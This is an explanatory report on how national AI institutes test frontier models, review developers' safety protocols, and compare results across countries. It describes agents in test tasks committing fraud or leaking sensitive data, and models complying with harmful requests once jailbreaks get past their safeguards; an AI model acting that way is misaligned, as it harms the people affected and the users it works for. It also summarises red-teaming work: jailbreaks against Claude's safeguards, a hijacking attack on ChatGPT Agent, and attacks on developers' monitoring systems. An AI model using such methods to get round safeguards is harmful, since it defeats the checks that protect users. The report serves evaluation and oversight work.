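# Cross-border review of frontier AI developers' safety protocols and mutual recognition among national AI institutes

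## What national AI institutes do, and what approving a safety protocol would mean

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the strongest models come from firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Institutes in other countries also mostly examine models from firms that answer to a foreign government.

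Frontier AI developers have written safety protocols, which are their own rules for handling severe risks. A government might review a protocol and give an opinion on it, or might approve it. A second government might then accept that approval instead of repeating the work. As of December 2026, little of this has happened. Institutes test models and compare methods, but none has announced that it approves developers' protocols, and no two governments are known to have agreed to recognise each other's approvals.

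### What a safety protocol contains

Developers call their written rules safety frameworks, frontier safety policies or safety protocols. A protocol covers how the developer looks for severe risks in a model, how it measures them and what it does to limit them. The core of a protocol is usually a promise about capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous without further precautions. One example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a weapon. The developer promises to test for such abilities and to put stated safeguards in place before going further with any model that reaches a threshold.

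*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the protocols of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the companies have capability thresholds, and eleven have measures to secure model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The protocols vary a good deal beyond that. Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic rely more than most on benchmark scores.

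METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample protocol for an imaginary developer, with risk tiers, mitigations and a rule for deciding whether to proceed. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A protocol can therefore have all the usual parts and still be too weak, which a checklist of those parts would not reveal.

Governments asked developers for safety protocols before they had much means of judging them. In October 2023, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of a summit it was hosting (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, many companies promised to publish such policies. Six months later, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) still saw limited consensus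 on what counts as a safety framework.

The case for official approval starts from a conflict of interest. A developer that sets its threshold high, or tests for it poorly, can release sooner, and outsiders will struggle to notice. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued similarly that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality and that governments could not verify the results of companies' own tests. The department added that tests touching on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee also argued that decisions about which risks society should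 accept belong to a government accountable to Parliament.

Under enforced self-regulation, a model that the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982, each firm writes rules fitted to its own operations, and a regulator either approves them or sends them back for strengthening. Approved rules are legally binding, so a firm that breaks its own rule commits an offence. The regulator also checks that the firm's internal inspectors are doing their job. The model appeals because a firm knows its technology better than any official does and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But the regulator has to understand every firm's rules well enough to spot self-serving omissions, and one with too few experts may end up approving whatever firms submit. AI developers already write their own safety protocols, but these lack public approval, and their legal force varies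 from country to country.

### Testing, review, approval and recognition

People often confuse four different acts when they talk about governments "checking" AI. The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where an American developer wants to offer a new model in Britain. Under its safety protocol, the company will not release a model that gives novices substantial help towards making a dangerous pathogen until filters reliably block that help.

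*Testing* examines the model. The UK institute would ask it hundreds of questions automatically, have biologists probe it in realistic scenarios, and run a trial in which novices attempt tasks with and without its help. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described these three methods in November 2024, after evaluating 16 models in its first year. In the invented case, novices with the model might get twice as far as novices without it. That result would apply only to one version of one model, and it would not settle what the company ought to do.

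In a *review*, the institute examines the protocol or the evidence behind it. Its staff ask whether "substantial help" has a definite meaning, whether the company's own tests would catch a model that had crossed the threshold, and who inside the company could override the rule. If they conclude that the threshold is too high, they tell the company, which may lower it, argue, or do nothing.

To count as *approval*, an official's decision must have a legal consequence. Suppose Parliament had barred the release of any model whose developer lacked an approved protocol. The official's decision on the American company's protocol would then determine whether the company could release its models in Britain. The official would need published criteria, a way to withdraw approval if the company changed the protocol or a later model had capabilities it did not adequately cover, and probably an appeal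 procedure. Test results alone would not show whether the protocol was adequate, because a weak model is harmless even under a bad protocol, and a good protocol may keep a dangerous model from being released.

*Recognition* means accepting another government's decision. If an American authority had already approved the protocol, Britain could treat that approval as its own and let the company enter the British market without a second examination. When two countries agree to do this for each other, the arrangement is called mutual recognition. A more cautious British authority could use the American file as evidence but still make its own decision, which regulators call reliance.

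The order of the four acts matters because a government can only recognise an approval that somebody has given. Institutes regularly perform the first act, sometimes together. The UK and US institutes, for example, jointly tested two American models before release in late 2024. Institutes also do some work that comes close to the second act. In July 2026, the UK institute published early lessons from attacking AI companies' internal monitoring systems (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*). Those systems are safeguards, which are closer to a protocol than a model's raw ability is.

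### From Bletchley to the Network

The institutes date from the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On its second day, ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, that government agencies would test new models before and after deployment. According to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, each government would build its own testing capacity and develop its own approach to regulation, and shared testing standards might follow later. Britain turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into the UK institute. The US institute began work in early 2024 inside NIST, the federal standards agency.

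Both have since changed their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

Japan, Singapore and the European Union set up their own bodies in early 2024, and the institutes began signing bilateral agreements. The UK institute announced one with the French research institute Inria in February 2024 and one with its American counterpart in April, covering joint tests, access to models and staff exchanges. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, a wider group of governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes based on it.

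In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS noted that the signatories of the Seoul text wanted "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but set no specific goals or mechanisms. They listed only things that cooperation "may include", such as coordinated research and the exchange of evaluations. Membership was also unsettled. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become founding members, and Kenya joined instead in September.

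The ten members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) they chose four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results "as appropriate";
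- testing, where the aim is common best practice, and where members may run joint exercises and share results from domestic evaluations, again "as appropriate";
- guidance, meaning shared approaches to such things as interpreting test results, "where appropriate";
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, through sharing information and technical tools, "where appropriate".

Each area has an escape clause, and the verbs are mostly "plan" and "intend". An institute could withhold a full report on a dangerous model from the other nine members without breaking any term of the statement. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, listed several practical reasons for such caution: findings about a model can be commercially sensitive and can bear on national security, the institutes have different legal mandates, and some have far less technical capacity than others.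 Members would probably not have signed a firm duty to share. Recognition requires more than sharing, since the recognising country has to act on what it receives, and the founding text contains no commitment to accept anyone's results or approvals.

The members also did not take up safety protocols as a separate topic, although Adan and colleagues had urged the Network just before the San Francisco meeting to work towards consensus on what a safety framework should be. The Network has concentrated on testing methods instead.

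The change of name in December 2025 made that official. After a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and the United Kingdom as coordinator. The statement came out on 8 December, and MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

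Their work since then has been technical. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed evaluators should state what they are evaluating for before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report their elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and repeated attempts used to bring out the most a model can do. Members had not settled which information evaluators should share. The US institute, which had hosted the San Diego meeting, welcomed the emerging consensus as close to its own efforts, and NIST (2026) said it would keep using the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

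The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document (AI Security Institute, 2026). Australia published it as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It covers tests that software runs and scores without a person judging each answer. Guidance of this kind makes one country's test report easier for another to read, but it has no bearing on whether a protocol is good enough.

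### How the members differ

The ten members have similar names but are quite different kinds of organisation. The table follows CSIS's account of where several of them were housed in 2024, except for the UK's AI Security Institute, which began in the science department and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government website.

| Member | Where its institute sits | Kind of body |
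| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | NIST | Standards agency |
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Research and testing unit in central government |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government technology agency |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government-funded research organisation |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | University research centre |
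| European Union | European AI Office | Regulator with an AI safety unit |

France joined through a planned evaluation programme run by Inria and the national metrology laboratory. In 2024, Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create institutes. Australia now has one, which contributed to the 2026 guidance.

The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff in 2024 and annual budgets of around $10 million, while the UK institute had about £50 million a year. CSIS sorted the members' stated functions into nine types and found that most members shared seven of them, including research, testing, and publishing guidelines. Only the European Union's AI Office investigated breaches of domestic rules. It can demand information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

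These differences are at most a nuisance for joint research, but they matter more for approval. A university centre in Singapore can write an excellent critique of a protocol, but it would need new legal authority to permit or forbid anything. If the AI Office one day approved a protocol, most of its partners in the Network would have no equivalent decision to offer in return.

### The UK institute's refusal to certify

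The UK institute is among the best funded of the ten and now coordinates them. In its 2023 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The department had a technical reason for this caution, since evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that safeguards work. A model may therefore have a dangerous ability that testers failed to bring out.

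Others hoped the institutes would offer something closer to a seal of approval. CSIS compared them to the US agency that crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars, and imagined developers telling customers that a model had passed an institute's tests. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute ruled this out for itself, writing that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed the safety of a particular model.

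The AI Security Institute still took a similar position in October 2026, when models were far more capable. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it described new controls that developers urgently needed, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hoped instead to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

The institute was speaking only for itself, and ministers have left themselves more options. On the same day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the powers that Britain lacks, including a statutory right of access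 to models and the power to restrict or halt deployment. An authority with both powers would have much of what it needs to approve protocols, but Parliament has not created one.

On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four guardrails on which he wants governments to agree. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Such a check would be a review, and the announcement did not propose that developers should need anyone's approval. The UK institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

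## How the joint US–UK evaluations of 2024 worked

In late 2024, the UK and US institutes tested two American models together: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1. The institutes signed their joint reports under their original names, US AISI and UK AISI. The reports are detailed enough to show what the institutes did together and what each did alone, and they did most of the testing separately.

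### How each institute got access

Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the memorandum of understanding between the institutes in April 2024. The institutes planned to build a common approach to testing and share information about models' capabilities and risks. Their most specific promise was to run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The AI Security Institute, in its notice of the agreement, also mentioned sharing access to models. However, only the developers could provide an unreleased model, and they had not signed the memorandum.

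The US institute secured that kind of access in August 2024 through separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each covered major new models before and after release. The institute also announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that it would work closely with its British partner to advise the two companies on possible safety improvements.

The UK institute had begun testing unreleased models through voluntary arrangements by February 2024, half a year earlier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still relies on the companies' goodwill.

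A developer's release date limits how much testing an institute can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, described three levels of effort. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Tests that added manual work and some probing by experts took one to two weeks. A thorough assessment, with full expert attacks and perhaps a trial with human users, could take several weeks. The institute planned to move up a level only if the quicker tests gave worrying or surprising results.

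### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024. They published their results on 19 November. Their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes "separate but complementary tests" in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes compared the model with its June 2024 version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

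In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had access to the model for a "limited period" before release, but gave no dates. They followed a common procedure. Staff first ran trial tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and software and ran the full tests.

In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, ran the model's proposed command inside a sealed virtual computer, and returned the output. It repeated this cycle until the model finished or ran out of steps. The US institute ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on Inspect, an open-source testing framework that the UK institute had built, so the two institutes shared some software even where they set different tasks.

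**Biology.** The US institute used 1,166 questions from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark of practical laboratory research. With programming tools, the model did slightly better than PhD-level experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading data tables and did clearly worse on laboratory protocols, figures and the design of cloning experiments. The questions covered ordinary research skills and left out knowledge specific to biological weapons. Biology is the subject where governments have most reason to keep results secret. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two institutes agreed.

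**Hacking.** Both institutes tested the model on challenges like those in hacking competitions, where a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 15 of them from a public competition. Experts had written the other 32 privately, so their answers were less likely to be in the model's training data.

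The UK testers also graded their challenges by the skill required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. On a few tasks that the model had failed, the testers gave it hints to see how much help it needed. In one task with three vulnerabilities, the model consistently found two, but even with extra hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic weakness at the centre of the task.

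**Software and AI development.** The US institute chose nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to make a machine-learning model more accurate or faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The UK institute's suite covered 14 families of tasks, such as repairing faulty servers, debugging code and answering research questions. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had created just over half of the families. The tasks took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours each.

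Both institutes tested safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Both took harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection. The UK institute added other sets, including a private one about criminal activity that it had developed in consultation with the Home Office. The US institute used publicly known attack methods and others from the UK institute.

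### The tests of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. They reused most of their earlier tests and added the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the comparison models. This time they tested three of the four areas, leaving out safeguards. As before, they gave OpenAI their initial findings before release and did not say how long their access had lasted.

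The institutes received an early version of the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and that it lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they made further corrections and ran everything again. They cautioned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

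The US institute had more help from other agencies for o1 than it had reported for Sonnet. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

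o1 scored below human experts on most biology question sets, though with tools it came close to them on DNA and protein sequences. It matched the experts on cloning when the testers ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The US institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Scores generally fell, partly because the model was often off by one when a count had to be exact. The UK institute again did not publish its biology results.

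### How far the two institutes agreed

The table gives the main scores from the two reports. The hacking scores are the share of challenges a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The US machine-learning score is measured on a scale from no improvement to the best human result. The remaining UK scores are success rates per attempt.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
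| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking, Cybench | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine-learning engineering | UK | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

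Both institutes found that the upgrade had made little difference to Sonnet's hacking ability, though the percentages make their results look further apart. The US institute placed the model just below its best competitor on Cybench, with 13 challenges solved instead of 14. The UK institute placed it ahead at apprentice level, with five solved instead of four. Both institutes treated differences of this size as within the margin of error.

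The US and UK tests ranked o1 and the upgraded Sonnet in opposite orders. In the US test, o1 solved 18 of Cybench's 40 challenges, four more than Sonnet, while in the UK test it trailed Sonnet at both skill levels. The UK institute considered o1 within the margin of error of the best models, so the difference may be partly chance. The choice of tasks probably mattered too. o1 solved three challenges that no other model solved, and all three were about cryptography, which accounts for 15 of the Cybench challenges. The UK institute's scheme of hacking skills had no separate category for cryptography. If a government had read only one set of results, its view of whether o1 was an advance would have depended on which set it read.

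The machine learning results show how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. The US institute found that Sonnet got more than halfway to the best human results, while the UK institute found that it succeeded 5% of the time. The US test gave credit for partial improvement, whereas the UK test counted an attempt as a success only if it scored above 80%. The UK test also had only two kinds of task, which took human experts between one and six hours. Both results can be correct, but neither institute could have substituted the other's number for its own without knowing these details.

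The two institutes' tests were most alike on safeguards, and their findings there agreed. The UK institute attacked the upgraded Sonnet with a method it had developed against the June version. The model complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests on the first attempt and with 98% at least once in five attempts. The UK graders marked only whether the model had complied. The US institute tried the same method but had a language model grade each answer for helpfulness from one to five. At least half of the answers scored four or five, whereas 98% scored one without the attack.

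The institutes shared an attack method and some of the questions, so their results were not fully independent. But the US institute got similar results with publicly known methods, so the conclusion did not depend on the UK institute's method alone. The UK institute judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes noted that researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

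Sonnet's scores also changed between the two reports. When the US institute retested the upgraded Sonnet for the o1 report, the model's machine-learning score fell from 57% to 49%, and its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%. In the UK institute's tests, its apprentice-level hacking score rose from 36% to 46%. By then the testers were using the public release, and the US institute had allowed more attempts and more steps in the machine-learning test. The published average also covers eight tasks, although the text still describes nine. The changes are small enough to be chance, but another government citing the US institute's score for Sonnet would have had to give the date.

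The reports also contain a few errors. The technical report's opening summary of o1's hacking results gives 46% for apprentice-level tasks, but the detailed results and the public summary give 36%. A second institute would need access to the underlying records to catch many such errors.

### What the developers and the public received

In each evaluation, the institutes gave the developer private findings before the model's release and published a summary and technical report afterwards, 28 days after release for Sonnet and 13 days for o1. Neither technical report records any change the developer made in response to the findings.

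The institutes gave no verdict on either model, and in both reports they warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a system was "safe or appropriate for release". They also did not compare the results with the thresholds in Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety protocols, or judge whether those thresholds were set at the right level. UK AISI was still working on its own thresholds. In October 2024, it described a long-term plan to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide in advance which results would cross it. Without such a rule, there is no way to tell whether solving 36% of apprentice-level challenges should have delayed a release.

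The institutes found that known attacks could get past Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic still put the model on sale. That decision may still have been reasonable, because most of the measured abilities were no better than those of skilled humans, and developers have other protections against misuse that the institutes did not assess. But the decision was Anthropic's, and neither institute had the power to block the release if it had disagreed.

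The institutes also declined to decide which requests a model should refuse, and measured only how well the model's existing refusals held up. They wrote that what counts as harmful is often subjective and that rules and responsibilities differ between the United States and the United Kingdom. Two governments could share measurements of refusals even if they disagreed about what the safeguards should block, but they would have to resolve that disagreement before either could accept the other's approval of a protocol.

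A low score was weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a high one, because the testers had little time, spent much less than a human would have been paid for the same tasks, and expected users to find better ways of getting results from the models. The UK institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities.

### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, the institutes had moved from single pre-release tests to repeated work on safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US and British institutes' joint research and evaluations led both companies to improve their security. UK AISI wrote in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

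Under separate agreements with the two institutes, Anthropic let both test its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to misuse a model. The institutes examined several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received, including models with and without protections, internal documents about the safeguards and the filters' live scores. The testers found a range of weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching a single fault.

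Some of this came closer to reviewing a protocol than the 2024 tests had, because it dealt with Anthropic's procedures. The company said the two institutes had usefully challenged its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored models after release and how quickly it could respond. Their advice was still not binding.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the institutes working on different problems. The US institute examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Starting in May 2025, the UK institute spent several months testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI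 more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and the British testers attacked them again. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked on every kind of request, and their attempts set off many of OpenAI's alerts.

The 2025 exchanges probably improved the companies' security more than the 2024 tests did, because the institutes could check whether a fix worked, but they gave other governments less published information to use. The institutes had published their own scores and methods in 2024, whereas in 2025 they issued short statements and referred readers to the companies' posts, in which the developers chose what to report about their own safeguards.

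The US and UK institutes continued to get access through separate agreements with developers. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the British government had memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere by the end of 2025, all with commitments to work with the institute. In May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered testing before release. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the US institute had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. Microsoft announced partnerships with both institutes on the same day, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026).

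The institutes also published many tests of their own. In 2026 the UK institute reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the US institute assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Apart from the Network's exercises, NIST's list of 2026 announcements includes only one joint test of a particular model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

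Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes reported on its hacking abilities on 23 July. They tested the model after its release and did not depend on early access, and Moonshot was foreign to both governments. The 2024 reports listed British and American tests separately, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one set of results under both names.

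The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome is being able to run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed all eight of the UK institute's tasks in planning and carrying out attacks at apprentice level or above.

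The institutes called the Kimi K3 results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to some of their tests, and the simulated network had no defenders. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. As with Sonnet and o1, they made no recommendation about release and did not assess Moonshot's safety protocol.

Jointly testing an American model before release still requires the developer to give both institutes access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute might not get the two companies' newest models.

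## Whether two institutes testing the same model get the same result

When a government accepts a foreign institute's test result, it assumes that its own institute would have found much the same thing. If results depended partly on who ran the test, a developer could take its model to the institute with the least demanding methods. Governments that accept each other's chemical safety data can rely on laboratories to follow agreed test methods, but AI institutes have only begun to write such methods.

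In late 2024 the US and UK institutes ranked o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders on hacking, but they used different tasks. The Network's three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025 are better evidence, because members gave the same tasks to the same models and studied what else could change the score.

### Choices that move a score

A tester has to settle many details before a model answers a single question, and most of them can raise or lower the result:

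- The prompt contains the instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. It may also tell the model to reason step by step before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting.
- Sampling settings control how the model picks each next word. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the likeliest word, and at a high one it takes more chances.
- Tools let the model run programs or search files. A limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, decides how long it can keep working.
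- The number of attempts matters because of how testers count them. A task solved in three attempts out of ten adds 0.3 to an average, but it adds a full point to a count of tasks solved at least once.
- The grader may be a program that looks for an exact answer, a person, or a second language model acting as judge.
- The language of the test affects both the model's ability and its safeguards.

Elicitation involves several of these choices at once, and an institute with more time and better engineers will usually get better performance from the same model. The provider that runs the model can also affect the result, since some providers store the weights in a less precise form to save money.

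### The 2024 pilot

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. Institutes will rarely have better conditions for getting the same result. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were public, so they did not depend on a developer for access. They chose public benchmarks on which strong models already scored well, because they wanted to study the testing process. Their experts met every week and recorded their settings.

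The US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Each gave it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. Singapore still got 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. After the teams corrected these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A government that had received only the original 89.9% could not have known that the test software caused much of the shortfall.

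The results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed instead because the institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
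| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The US team had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was more than nine points above the UK's. Debugging cannot remove a difference like this, because each score is correct for the prompt that produced it. The institutes would have to agree beforehand on how much effort to put into improving prompts. In the pilot they also reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which is more informative for another government than any single score.

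Only the US institute ran the remaining benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US team wrote all its worked examples in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in other languages.

### Graders who disagree

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore institute gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks.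 A third model judged every answer, and people from the participating institutes then labelled the answers.

Human labelers rated 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable on average. The judge disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

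In the Japanese team's data, human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, but the judge caught only 41 of them. An institute relying on the judge would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, while one using annotators would have reported about 20% for the same answers. The judge never rejected an answer the annotators had accepted, so all its errors made the model look safer.

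Human graders were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer reversed an earlier judgement. In one case, the French and English answers about disabling copyright protections were similar, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. National law affected the grading too. The Canadian team pointed out that some requests for copyrighted text were harmless in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired. Translation could also change the question, as when an English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it.

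Somewhat reassuringly, Vij and colleagues found that when a model's English and non-English answers received different labels, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, with the same settings. This part of the exercise came closest to an independent reproduction, but the published findings do not compare their scores with Singapore's.

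### The agent exercise

Members published their third exercise, on agents, in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. The reports on both 2025 exercises list every Network member except the United States as a participant, although the hacking tests used the US institute's version of Cybench.

One part, led by Singapore, used 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two language models served as judges. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. These disagreement rates were higher than in the earlier exercise, but the tasks and models had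 also changed.

Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to assess a whole series of actions. When an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, the human annotators counted this as partial compliance, while some of the judges passed it. Annotators also disagreed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The report's own chapters give different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French one.

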